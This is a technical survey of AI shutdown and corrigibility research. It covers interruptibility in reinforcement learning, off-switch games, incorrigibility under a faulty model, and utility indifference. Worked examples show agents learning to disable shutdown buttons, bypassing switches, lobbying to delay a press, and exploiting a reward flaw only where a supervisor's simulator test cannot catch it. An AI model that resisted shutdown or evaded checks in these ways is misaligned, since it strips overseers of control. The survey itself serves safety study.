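The theorems also assume a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent off state violates this assumption, so the protection covers overrides of the agent's actions but not shutdown modelled as a state. If a button press moves the world into an off state, shutdown is part of the transition probabilities, which Q-learning takes fully into account. A Q-learning agent trained on the original running example would therefore learn to disable the button.

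### Modified-action MDPs

Langlois and Everitt generalise the interruption operator with the modified-action MDP, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary MDP. This function gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can depend on the whole policy, not just on what the policy would do in state s. For example, a supervisor might test the policy in a simulator before letting it act. The model also covers worn-out motors and other damage that changes what a robot does. *Discovering Agents* makes explicit that the agent sees the state when it decides, but not the outcome of the modification.

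In an ordinary MDP, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With modified actions they come apart:

| Method | Policy it aims at | Incentive to avoid states with overrides | Incentive to shape the policy so that no override occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best if nothing modified the actions | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa (next action drawn from the agent's policy) | the same | no | no |
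| Empirical Sarsa (next action as executed) | allows for later overrides but not for one at the present step | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies and other black-box search | highest reward actually received | yes | yes |

Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa converge if the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action. For empirical Sarsa, this also requires that a policy of the required kind exists, and they construct a case in which none does. Black-box search tries out policies and keeps those that score well, so it can keep any trick that raises the score.

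Researchers had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, learning the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides, so that distinction doesn't fully explain the difference. REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly in proportion to the rewards that follow, fits none of the four rows. In a one-step test in which the actions a policy favoured became the least likely to be executed, REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with 0.55 for black-box search and −0.46 for the other three methods.

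An experiment with a simulated supervisor shows how far the policies can diverge. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, then either completes it honestly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulator. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

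Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried the exploit everywhere and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulator, where nobody checked, and used the exploit there. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation, used the exploit in reality and earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour reveals the flaw to the supervisor. That seems right if the supervisor is watching and can fix the reward, but an agent that keeps attempting the exploit is safe only as long as the check stops it.

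### The off-switch task of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into an early test for agents built on neural networks. An agent on a small grid must walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50, losing 1 at every step. One cell in the corridor interrupts the agent with probability 0.5 and holds it there until the run ends, after at most 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, but doing so makes its path longer. Pressing the button gives the highest expected reward, but the researchers wanted an agent that ignores it.

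They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to disable the interruption. As Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, Rainbow, an elaboration of Q-learning, did not. The experiments are old and small, but two details of the Rainbow set-up still matter to anyone who wants to rely on the theory.

First, Rainbow had to learn from the executed action. When the agent proposed "left" and the interruption substituted "up", the program had to record "up", which required a small code change. In the running example, a program that recorded WORK during a forced wait would use a target of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for WORK, and its estimate would fall from 10 to 9.9. If this error were repeated often enough, even a Q-learning agent would learn that a working button reduces the reward for work.

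The researchers also switched off multi-step targets, a standard part of Rainbow. These targets add up several actual rewards before using an estimate, so they include the effect of any interruption along the way. With three-step targets, the agent showed signs of on-policy learning in another task, where drinking whisky gives it a small reward but then makes it move mostly at random.

Langlois and Everitt reran both tasks with slight changes. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Individual virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated on the off switch, probably because of a fixed learning rate. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. An algorithm that ignores an operator's overrides also ignores damage to its own controls, unless the designer treats the two differently. If the designer recorded the action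 the agent chose, before the whisky altered it, drunkenness would become part of the transition probabilities and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

The choice of what to record may also explain an apparent counterexample. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learning agent that received a reward of 10 for each step in one cell of a grid and −1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human occasionally pressed a button and moved the agent away from the rewarding cell by remote control. The agent learned to make a detour and disable the button, which raised its total reward to 9,945 out of a possible 9,967. The paper does not discuss this explanation, but the result would be expected if the program treated the remote-controlled moves as events in the world rather than as the agent's own actions.

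As a remedy, Riedl and Harrison fed the agent a simulation during each interruption, so that it seemed to the agent that it was still in the rewarding cell. After the human released control, a copy of the agent that could not learn steered the real body back to that cell, and then the original took over again. With this method, the agent scored the full 9,967 and left the button alone. When they skipped the copy's return journey and also changed the layout and rewards, the agent disabled the button every time. They do not prove that the full method always works, and they warn that it gives no guarantee against an agent that can inspect and alter its own circuits or code.

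### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can distort what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though it loses some reward for doing so. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, and Adam can still brake at any time, but he is now afraid to.

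Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not carry over easily, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and the agents may never settle on a stable combination. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead impose two conditions on the learning process:

- exploration must continue without limit as θ rises to 1;
- given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities of the next estimates must not depend on θ.

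Whether Q-learning meets the second condition depends on what each agent can see. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. B has come to prefer 0 but chooses at random a fifth of the time. Without interruptions, B plays 0 with probability 0.9, so playing 0 is worth 0.9 to A. If B obeys an interruption with probability 0.9 at every step, it plays 0 with probability only 0.09. A then learns that 0 is a poor choice, although the rules of the game haven't changed.

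This happens if A is an independent learner, which records only its own actions. A joint-action learner records both agents' actions and keeps a separate estimate for each of the four combinations. The pair (0, 0) always earns 1, however often interruptions occur, so the estimates remain correct. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners meet both conditions if they explore enough and use an update like that of Q-learning. However, with five agents that have four actions each, a joint-action learner needs 1,024 estimates per state, while an independent learner needs only four.

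For independent learners, the paper proposes sending every agent a signal that shows whether any agent was interrupted during the step, so that they can all discard interrupted steps. This works because, in the model, an interruption depends on the state and the chosen actions but not on what happens next. If operators instead labelled steps as interrupted after seeing a bad outcome, discarding those steps would remove the bad outcomes from the data, and the agents would learn that such outcomes never occur.

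Even the joint-action guarantee covers only individual updates. Interruptions can still make some updates more frequent than others. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns, this may make one of them more likely.

### When the agent's model includes the interruption

All these repairs change what a program does with sampled experience, so they don't help an agent that plans with a correct model of the interruption. In the interrupted version of the running example, such an agent works out in advance the policy that Sarsa learns from experience, which is to disable the button. Even Q-learning would reach that policy if it trained in a model that treated forced waiting as part of the world's transitions.

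Orseau and Armstrong prove that one planning agent meets the weaker definition of safe interruptibility when θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). The agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, plans optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. Like AIXI, it is purely theoretical, and they offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down.

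The result depends on the agent's models predicting observations from actions but not predicting the actions themselves, so a forced action is never evidence against them. When the agent plans, it assumes that it will carry out its own later choices. Even if it learned everything about the button's wiring, it could still fail to account for a press changing what it does. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) classify this approach as ignorance, because the agent behaves as if a particular event could not happen. They list it alongside indifference, which can be produced by adding compensating rewards, and uncertainty about the reward.

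Keeping an agent ignorant of interruptions has drawbacks even when it works. The agent has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its operators stop at 2 a.m. every night. The robot ought to finish or secure its work beforehand, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution. The agent also has no reason to keep its button working. In the running example, the Q-learning agent leaves the button alone because disabling it wastes a step, and it would disable the button if that saved a step.

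A designer can also try to remove the agent's option of interfering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility more broadly, as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through a mechanism the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build shutdown and override controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. In the running example, this would remove PREVENT from the list of actions. That works for a planning agent too, as long as the designer has found every action with the same effect.

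## When the agent or the human lacks information

In the models so far, the agent knew what its work was worth, so it could not learn anything about its goal from a stop request. An agent that is unsure whether its work does good or harm may obey for the sake of its ordinary objective, because the person making the request may know better. How far the agent defers depends on what each side knows and on whether the agent's model of the human is correct.

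### Shutting down on a belief

In a POMDP, the value of action a at belief b is

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)

where the first sum runs over states, the second over observations, and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. Shutting down is optimal at b exactly when

Q(b, OFF) ≥ Q(b, a) for every other action a

If the off reward is 0, OFF has a value of 0 at every belief, so the agent should shut down when no other action has a positive value.

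Suppose the agent in the running example does not know whether a step of work earns 1 or −1. The reward is the same for every step, and b is now the probability that the work is useful. If the agent never finds out, working forever is worth 10b − 10(1 − b) = 20b − 10, so shutting down is optimal when b is at most 0.5. Only the average reward matters here because, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*, an agent in an MDP that cannot learn more about the reward function can replace its uncertainty with the average.

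If one step of work reveals whether the work is harmful, the agent can try a step and shut down if it is. This plan has an expected value of (2b − 1) + 0.9 × 10b = 11b − 1, so shutting down at once is optimal only when b is at most 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that can learn from its work therefore keeps running for some values of b at which an agent that cannot learn would shut down.

A stop request can also change the belief. Suppose that the work reveals nothing and b = 0.6, so that working forever is worth 2. The operator asks the agent to stop in 90% of cases where the work is harmful and 10% of cases where it is useful. After a request, the probability that the work is useful falls to

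0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1/7

Working forever is now worth about −7.1, and the agent shuts down. If no request comes, the probability rises to 0.93 and working is worth about 8.6.

In the earlier models, a press affected only the agent's options, by moving it to the off state or handing control to someone else. A request can change the agent's options, its belief about whether the work is useful, or both. For instance, an operator who gets no response may cut the power, so the transition probabilities after a request differ from those before it. If the operator presses the button in random drills, equally often whether the work is useful or harmful, the belief stays at 0.6, and the agent keeps working unless the press also removes that option.

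### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this idea into a game between a human and a robot. The robot has one action in mind, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot does not, but the robot's objective is to maximise value for the human. The robot moves first and can

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- tell the human what it intends to do and wait, after which the human either lets it act or switches it off;
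- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the same values as working forever in the example above.

| Robot's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and the human always decides correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, and the human errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

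With a human who never errs, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because it avoids a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. Theorem 1 of the paper shows more generally that waiting is never worse than either alternative if the human allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on U. If the human allowed the action with a fixed probability p, regardless of its value, waiting would be worth 2p. Acting at once is worth 2, which is never less than 2p, so the robot would have no reason to keep the switch working. A robot that treats its human's choice as a chance event in the environment is in the same position as the agent in the original running example.

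If the human errs at rate e, waiting is at least as good as acting when 6 − 10e ≥ 2, or e ≤ 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of doing harm. More generally, with values of +10 and −10, a robot that thinks the action is good with probability q ≥ 0.5 should wait only if the human's error rate is at most 1 − q. A robot that is 99% sure should therefore defer only to a human who errs at most 1% of the time. A robot that is completely sure should defer only to a human who never errs, as the paper's Corollary 1 also states.

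People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a human who allows an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. When U is +10 or −10, she errs about 27% of the time if β = 10, and reaches the limit of 40% at β ≈ 25. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the better alternative is

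Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. If μ = 2 and the human decides by coin toss, the slope is zero and Δ = −2 × 0.5 = −1. The first term exceeds the second only if the robot is uncertain enough and the human is responsive enough.

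An agent can have good reason to resist shutdown when it is confident about what to do and the human is a poor judge of its actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler cannot judge its driving well.

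Making a robot extremely unsure of everything to secure its obedience would leave it of little use. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what customers wanted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, but disabling the switch, finding out U for itself and then deciding would be worth 6 to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such alternatives could bring back the incentive to disable the switch. This seriously limits how well the game models a capable agent, which might learn what people want from many other sources. The game also has only one round and no penalty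 for asking. With a penalty of more than 4, the robot would act at once even if the human never erred.

Uncertainty about human preferences is not the only way to motivate deference. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, for example, does not rely on it.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Each side receives its own observation, and the robot then acts, waits or switches itself off as before. Both still want the same outcome, and the human still reasons perfectly.

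In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains deletion code written for one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following values, and not running it is worth 0.

| Human sees | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
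|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing from being asked, so she decides based on the code's average value for each version. She switches the assistant off on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and lets it run on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she lets it run on version 2.0 and blocks it on version 1.0. Legacy code contributes 3 − 1 = 2 to the total and modern code contributes 5, for an expected payoff of 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. The best assistant therefore bypasses its off switch half the time, even though it has the same payoffs as the human and she reasons without error.

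Both sides benefit from the bypass here. On version 1.0, a human who had to decide without knowing the code type would have blocked legacy code that was worth 3 to her. Avoiding this means that the assistant sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, at a loss of 1.

The answer is simpler in two extreme cases. If the assistant's observation adds nothing to what the human already knows, always waiting is optimal, which is why the original off-switch game favours deference. If the human's observation adds nothing to what the assistant already knows, the assistant never needs to wait. Both results hold even if neither side knows the full state. In the file example, either side could create one of these cases by telling the other everything it has seen. Whichever side was told could then make the decision, running the code only when it matched the version, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

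### Why more information can reduce deference

When both sides play optimally, more information never lowers the expected payoff, because they can ignore it and use the same policies as before. The same argument covers extra messages. Garber and colleagues count one situation as less informative than another only if it results from adding noise to each side's observation separately, though the noise may depend on shared randomness. Without this condition, a process that scrambles the two observations together could reveal a useful fact to the human that neither side knew before, such as whether the observations match.

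But nothing in this argument requires the better policies to involve more waiting. Garber and colleagues demonstrate this with three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

| Human's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always waits for her decision. She blocks the code on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and allows it on 2.0, for a payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she sees the full number, she also allows code on 1.1, and the assistant runs code A without asking but waits for her decision on code B. The payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

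The assistant stops asking about code A because the human would now allow it on 1.1, where it does harm, and block it on 1.0, where it helps. Waiting would be worth (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, while running the code without asking is worth 2/3. Her new knowledge is valuable for code B, where it lets her tell a loss of 5 from a gain of 3, and the best joint plan uses it only there.

Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait in fewer cases and lower the expected payoff. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a codebase, which helps a novice programmer but can harm an expert's work. An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs waits unless there are many. If it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

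A limited message channel has a similar effect. In an example by Garber and colleagues, the assistant always waits when it can send no messages. With two possible messages, they have it act alone in one of three situations. As printed, the example yields only a tie, because the assistant could earn the same payoff by always waiting and using its messages differently. The version below raises one payoff by half to remove the tie, and also doubles all the numbers. Every cell is equally likely.

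| Human sees | Assistant sees A1 | Assistant sees A2 | Assistant sees A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| B2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| B3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| B4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Without messages, the assistant waits every time and the human allows the action only when she sees B4, for a payoff of 60/12 = 5. With two messages, the assistant can tell her whether it has seen A1 or A2. She then also allows the action for the pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, which adds 20 to the total. No message is left for A3, so the assistant does best to act alone there, for a payoff of 79/12, or about 6.58. Waiting in A3 as well would require reusing a message and lower the payoff to 78/12, or 6.5. With three messages, the assistant can report everything it sees, so it can go back to waiting every time, and the payoff rises to 83/12, or about 6.92.

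Improving the channel slightly can therefore reduce deference, although full deference becomes optimal again once the channel is complete. A designer who measured progress by how often the assistant asked for permission would mistake the change from one message to two for a failure, even though it leaves the human better off.

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores being asked and decides only on what she sees herself, which they regard as a more realistic model of limited reasoning. Deference still drops in the three-version file example and the bug-fixing example, so those drops do not depend on the human inferring anything from the assistant's question. The guarantee about payoffs no longer holds, however, because giving her more information can lower the payoff. In one example the expected payoff is 1/2 when she sees a coarse signal and 1/3 when she sees a precise one,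 because with the precise signal she blocks actions that the assistant knows to be good. An assistant serving such a person could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

How much a question reveals also depends on how selectively the assistant asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds costs for asking and for overseeing. If the assistant asks only when it has detected a hazard, the question warns the human. If it asks every time, she learns nothing from the question and has to make the same decision in safe and hazardous cases.

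In these games, an assistant that bypasses its switch does so for the human's benefit. Garber and colleagues argue that the bypass can still matter, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about, and she may value being able to stop the assistant more than the model allows. The examples are small and purpose-built, and nobody has established how often their structure occurs in practice, but they refute the general claim that an agent with the right goal will always accept shutdown from a rational person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the same game as a starting point for agents that rank obedience above their task.

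### When the agent's model is wrong

All these agents have an accurate model of the situation. A shutdown button, however, is most useful when something in the agent's design has gone wrong. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines whether uncertainty about human preferences still produces obedience in that case. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework to which the off-switch game belongs.)

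Carey uses a supervision POMDP, in which the human sees the state and recommends an action at every step, and the agent decides whether to follow the recommendation. Only the human knows θ, a part of the state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can take a safe route worth 1, or a risky route worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. A correctly built agent learns about θ from the human's recommendations and takes the safe route when they indicate that θ = 1.

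With probability 0.1, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes that the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54 from that route, and only 1 from the safe route. The agent may still learn the true value of θ from the human's recommendations, but no value of θ would change its decision. A faulty agent and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time and yield −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the human can expect only −1.05.

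Carey then adds a terminal off state worth 0, which the agent can enter from a point along the risky route. The faulty agent behaves as before, ignoring the order to shut down because it still expects at least 2 from continuing. If the designer hard-codes obedience to that order, the human can recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. She then earns 1 from a correct agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. If she does this only when θ = 1 and otherwise lets the agent take the risky route, her average rises to 1.45, which is 2.5 more than without a working button.

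Hard-coding also fails if the agent can avoid the point where the button works. The faulty agent takes the detour because the human might otherwise stop it, which brings back the loss of 2.5. Offering the agent a reward of 100 for shutting down makes a faulty agent stop, but a correct agent stops too, and the human gets nothing from either. Carey also tries a shutdown reward equal to what the agent would have expected from continuing. In that version, the faulty agent accepts the button if it would lose 0.01 by taking the detour and avoids the button if it would gain 0.01.

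The worked examples all use the sign error, but Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. Suppose the agent has the correct reward function, 2 − 52θ, but its designer set the prior probability of θ = 1 far too low. The agent will continue along the risky route while it puts this probability below 1/26, or about 3.8%. A shutdown order from a human who errs 1% of the time multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 99. If the prior was below about 1 in 2,500, the agent will still be under the threshold after one such order and will carry on. Repeated orders would eventually make it stop, provided that it treated the human's mistakes as independent and its prior was not exactly zero.

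Testing the agent's model before trusting it does not fully solve this. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the agent obeys the human for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted her recommendations, and defers to her permanently if the model did badly. Suppose the model merges two different actions into one, and the agent carries out the worse of the two whenever it selects the merged action. It will predict her recommendations perfectly, pass the test and then do the wrong thing indefinitely, so it will never shut down if that was the better action.

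Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify, rather than on an error-free prior and reward function. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove or evade that module, and ideally a slight incentive to keep it. The examples do not measure how likely such errors are. The 10% is an assumption, and a reversed sign is a crude mistake that testing might catch. They do show that the guarantee in the off-switch game no longer holds when the agent's model is wrong, which may be when operators most need the button. Carey thinks the CIRL framework could still describe agents that meet these conditions, but does not construct such an agent.

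### What an agent learns from surviving

An agent may also be unsure how likely it is to be stopped. It can learn this from experience, but if shutdown is permanent, its experience includes only steps at which it was not shut down.

Martin and colleagues study this effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent whose death is modelled as missing probability, which is equivalent to an absorbing state with zero reward. They prove (Theorem 9) that in a safe environment, where no history carries any risk of death, AIXI's estimate of that risk falls to zero over time. Their other two theorems compare a risky environment with a safe counterpart that keeps the relative probabilities of all percepts but rescales them so that no probability is missing.

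By Theorem 10, the ratio of AIXI's belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe counterpart never rises. Each time the agent survives a step with a risk of death d, this ratio is multiplied by 1 − d. Only death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and a dead agent cannot update its beliefs. By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows falls to zero, even though the true risk may not.

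In the running example, suppose that the button either works, and someone presses it with probability 0.1 after every step, or has a broken wire and never works. Each possibility has a prior probability of 0.5. After n uninterrupted steps, the odds that the button works are 0.9ⁿ to 1.

| Steps survived | Belief that the button works | Estimated risk at the next step | Chance of surviving this long if it works |
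|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the button does work, the true risk stays at 10% per step, so an agent that survives for 50 steps underestimates it by a factor of about 200. The agent's reasoning is still correct. Out of 1,000 such agents, 500 would have a broken button and would all still be running after ten steps, along with about 174 of the 500 with a working one. Working buttons would then make up 174 of 674, or 26%, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to having one. Survivors with working buttons greatly underestimate their own risk, but they can't tell that their buttons work.

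This changes the agent's incentive to interfere. If the agent can permanently disable the button by giving up one step of work, disabling it is worth 9. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 if it is broken and about 5.26 if it works, so disabling it is better when the agent's belief that it works exceeds about 21%. The agent starts with a belief of 50%, so it disables the button. But if the agent cannot reach the button for the first 13 steps and nobody presses it in that time, the belief falls to about 20%, and the agent leaves the button alone. An operator could mistake this for acceptance of shutdown, when the agent only doubts that the button works.

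The belief changes only if the agent takes the risk. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent beside a cliff, where jumping means certain death and staying back is always safe. The agent never jumps, so its experience is the same in the risky environment as in the safe counterpart, and it never becomes more confident that jumping is safe. They conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. Similarly, an agent that disables its button at the first step learns nothing more about whether the button worked. However long it runs afterwards, it still assigns a 50% probability to the button having worked, and if someone repaired the button, it would have the same reason to disable it again.

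Theorem 11 also depends on AIXI's prior, which covers every computable environment and favours simple ones, so it does not extend to every Bayesian agent. The selection effect requires only that the agent never observes its own shutdown. If the button leads to a hand-back instead, the agent later resumes with a record of the interruption. In the example, a single interruption would rule out the broken wire and raise the agent's estimate of the risk to the true 10%.

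## Payments that make the agent indifferent to being stopped

A designer can make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by rewarding it for being stopped. The reward equals what the agent would have expected to earn by continuing. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed this method in 2010 under the name utility indifference. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* describes the method as the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem.

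In the running example, an agent that gets past the first step can expect 10 from working forever. Suppose that it earns nothing per step in the off state but receives a payment of 10 on entry. The three actions are then worth:

- LEAVE: 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 10
- PREVENT: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- PRESS: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The agent now ignores the button and works. PREVENT and PRESS are each worth one unit less than LEAVE, because interfering wastes one unit of reward. The probability of a press no longer affects the result, so LEAVE is worth 10 whether a press is unlikely or certain. The payment is only a number in the agent's objective, so the designer doesn't have to fund it.

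### Why a fixed payment fails

A payment fixed in advance has the same weakness as a fixed off reward: the range that keeps the agent from interfering moves with the value of its work. Suppose the agent learns, before its first action, how much its later work will yield, while the payment stays at 10:

| Later reward per step | Value of continuing | LEAVE | PREVENT | PRESS | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
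| 0.5 | 5 | 7.75 | 4.5 | 9 | PRESS |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | LEAVE |
| 2 | 20 | 14.5 | 18 | 9 | PREVENT |

If the payment matches the value of continuing, LEAVE is the best action in every row, by 1. Across the three rows, LEAVE is worth 5.5, 10 and 19, and each of the other two actions is worth 4.5, 9 and 18.

Soares and colleagues prove that both failures are general. The agent will act to make a button press less likely, even if it loses some reward by doing so, when the reward for shutdown is low enough, and it will act to make a press more likely when that reward is high enough. They give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown.

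*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how exact a fixed reward may have to be. A simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Each petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol car production, and −2 after that. Each electric car earns 1 throughout. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without an added payment, it lobbies for a later press, and with enough influence it delays the press past the end of the run.

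Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars built after the button press. At 2, the same reward as for a petrol car before the press, the agent did not lobby. At 1.5 it lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Waiting until the press to set the reward does not help if people then choose it, because the agent can lobby over their choice, so the program has to calculate the payment.

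### Calculating the payment

Soares and colleagues give the agent a normal objective U_N, which applies if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown objective U_S, which applies after a press. They then add a correction f to the shutdown objective. For a first action a,

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term adds the value of the work the agent loses by stopping. The second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, so that it gains nothing from having the button pressed. If continuing is worth 10 and a safe shutdown is worth 3 under U_S, the correction is 10 − 3 = 7.

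The agent receives the 7 after a press even if it refuses to shut down, because f depends only on what it did before the press. Its reason to obey is the other 3. The payment therefore makes the agent indifferent to whether a press occurs, and the shutdown objective makes it comply.

A hand-back needs a smaller payment, because the agent gets control back. If W is the value to the agent at the start of the hand-back, the matching payment is 10 − W. When nobody earns anything in the meantime, it depends on the return probability ρ as follows:

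| ρ | W | Matching payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.18 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

The payment can also be negative. If the human earns 2 a step and ρ is 0.1, W is 15.26, and the designer has to deduct 5.26 to stop the agent from provoking a hand-back.

After collecting a lump sum, the agent loses reward on each further step without control, so it will reclaim control early if it can. The designer can avoid this by giving the agent a reward of 1 for each step of the hand-back, instead of whatever the human earns. The agent's position is then worth 10 at every step, with or without control, so it gains nothing by shortening or prolonging the interruption.

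### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues prove that before any press, the agent ranks its actions by E[U_N | no press, a]. It therefore acts exactly like an agent that has the normal objective and is certain nobody will press the button. Acting this way keeps it from interfering but also causes several defects.

Like the Q-learning agent that ignores interruptions, this agent has no reason to keep its button working. Suppose the wire to the button is broken and the agent could mend it during the first step, losing 0.1 of that step's reward. Mending it is worth 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 and leaving it broken is worth 10, so the agent leaves it broken. It would also disable a working button if that raised its reward by 0.01. In the car factory, an agent with a balancing payment left the button alone if interfering cut that step's output by 1%, and pressed or disabled it if interfering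 raised output by 1%. Holtman's remedy is to build the button so that interfering always takes substantial resources. That may be hard to guarantee against an agent that can find methods its designers missed.

The agent also does not prepare for being stopped. Suppose that instead of earning 1 in the first step, it can start a larger job that pays an extra 1.5 in the second step, but only if it is still running. With an even chance of a press, the larger job brings in 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.675 on average, so the operators would prefer the certain 1. But the payment covers the lost 1.5 if a press comes, so the agent values the larger job at 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and starts it.

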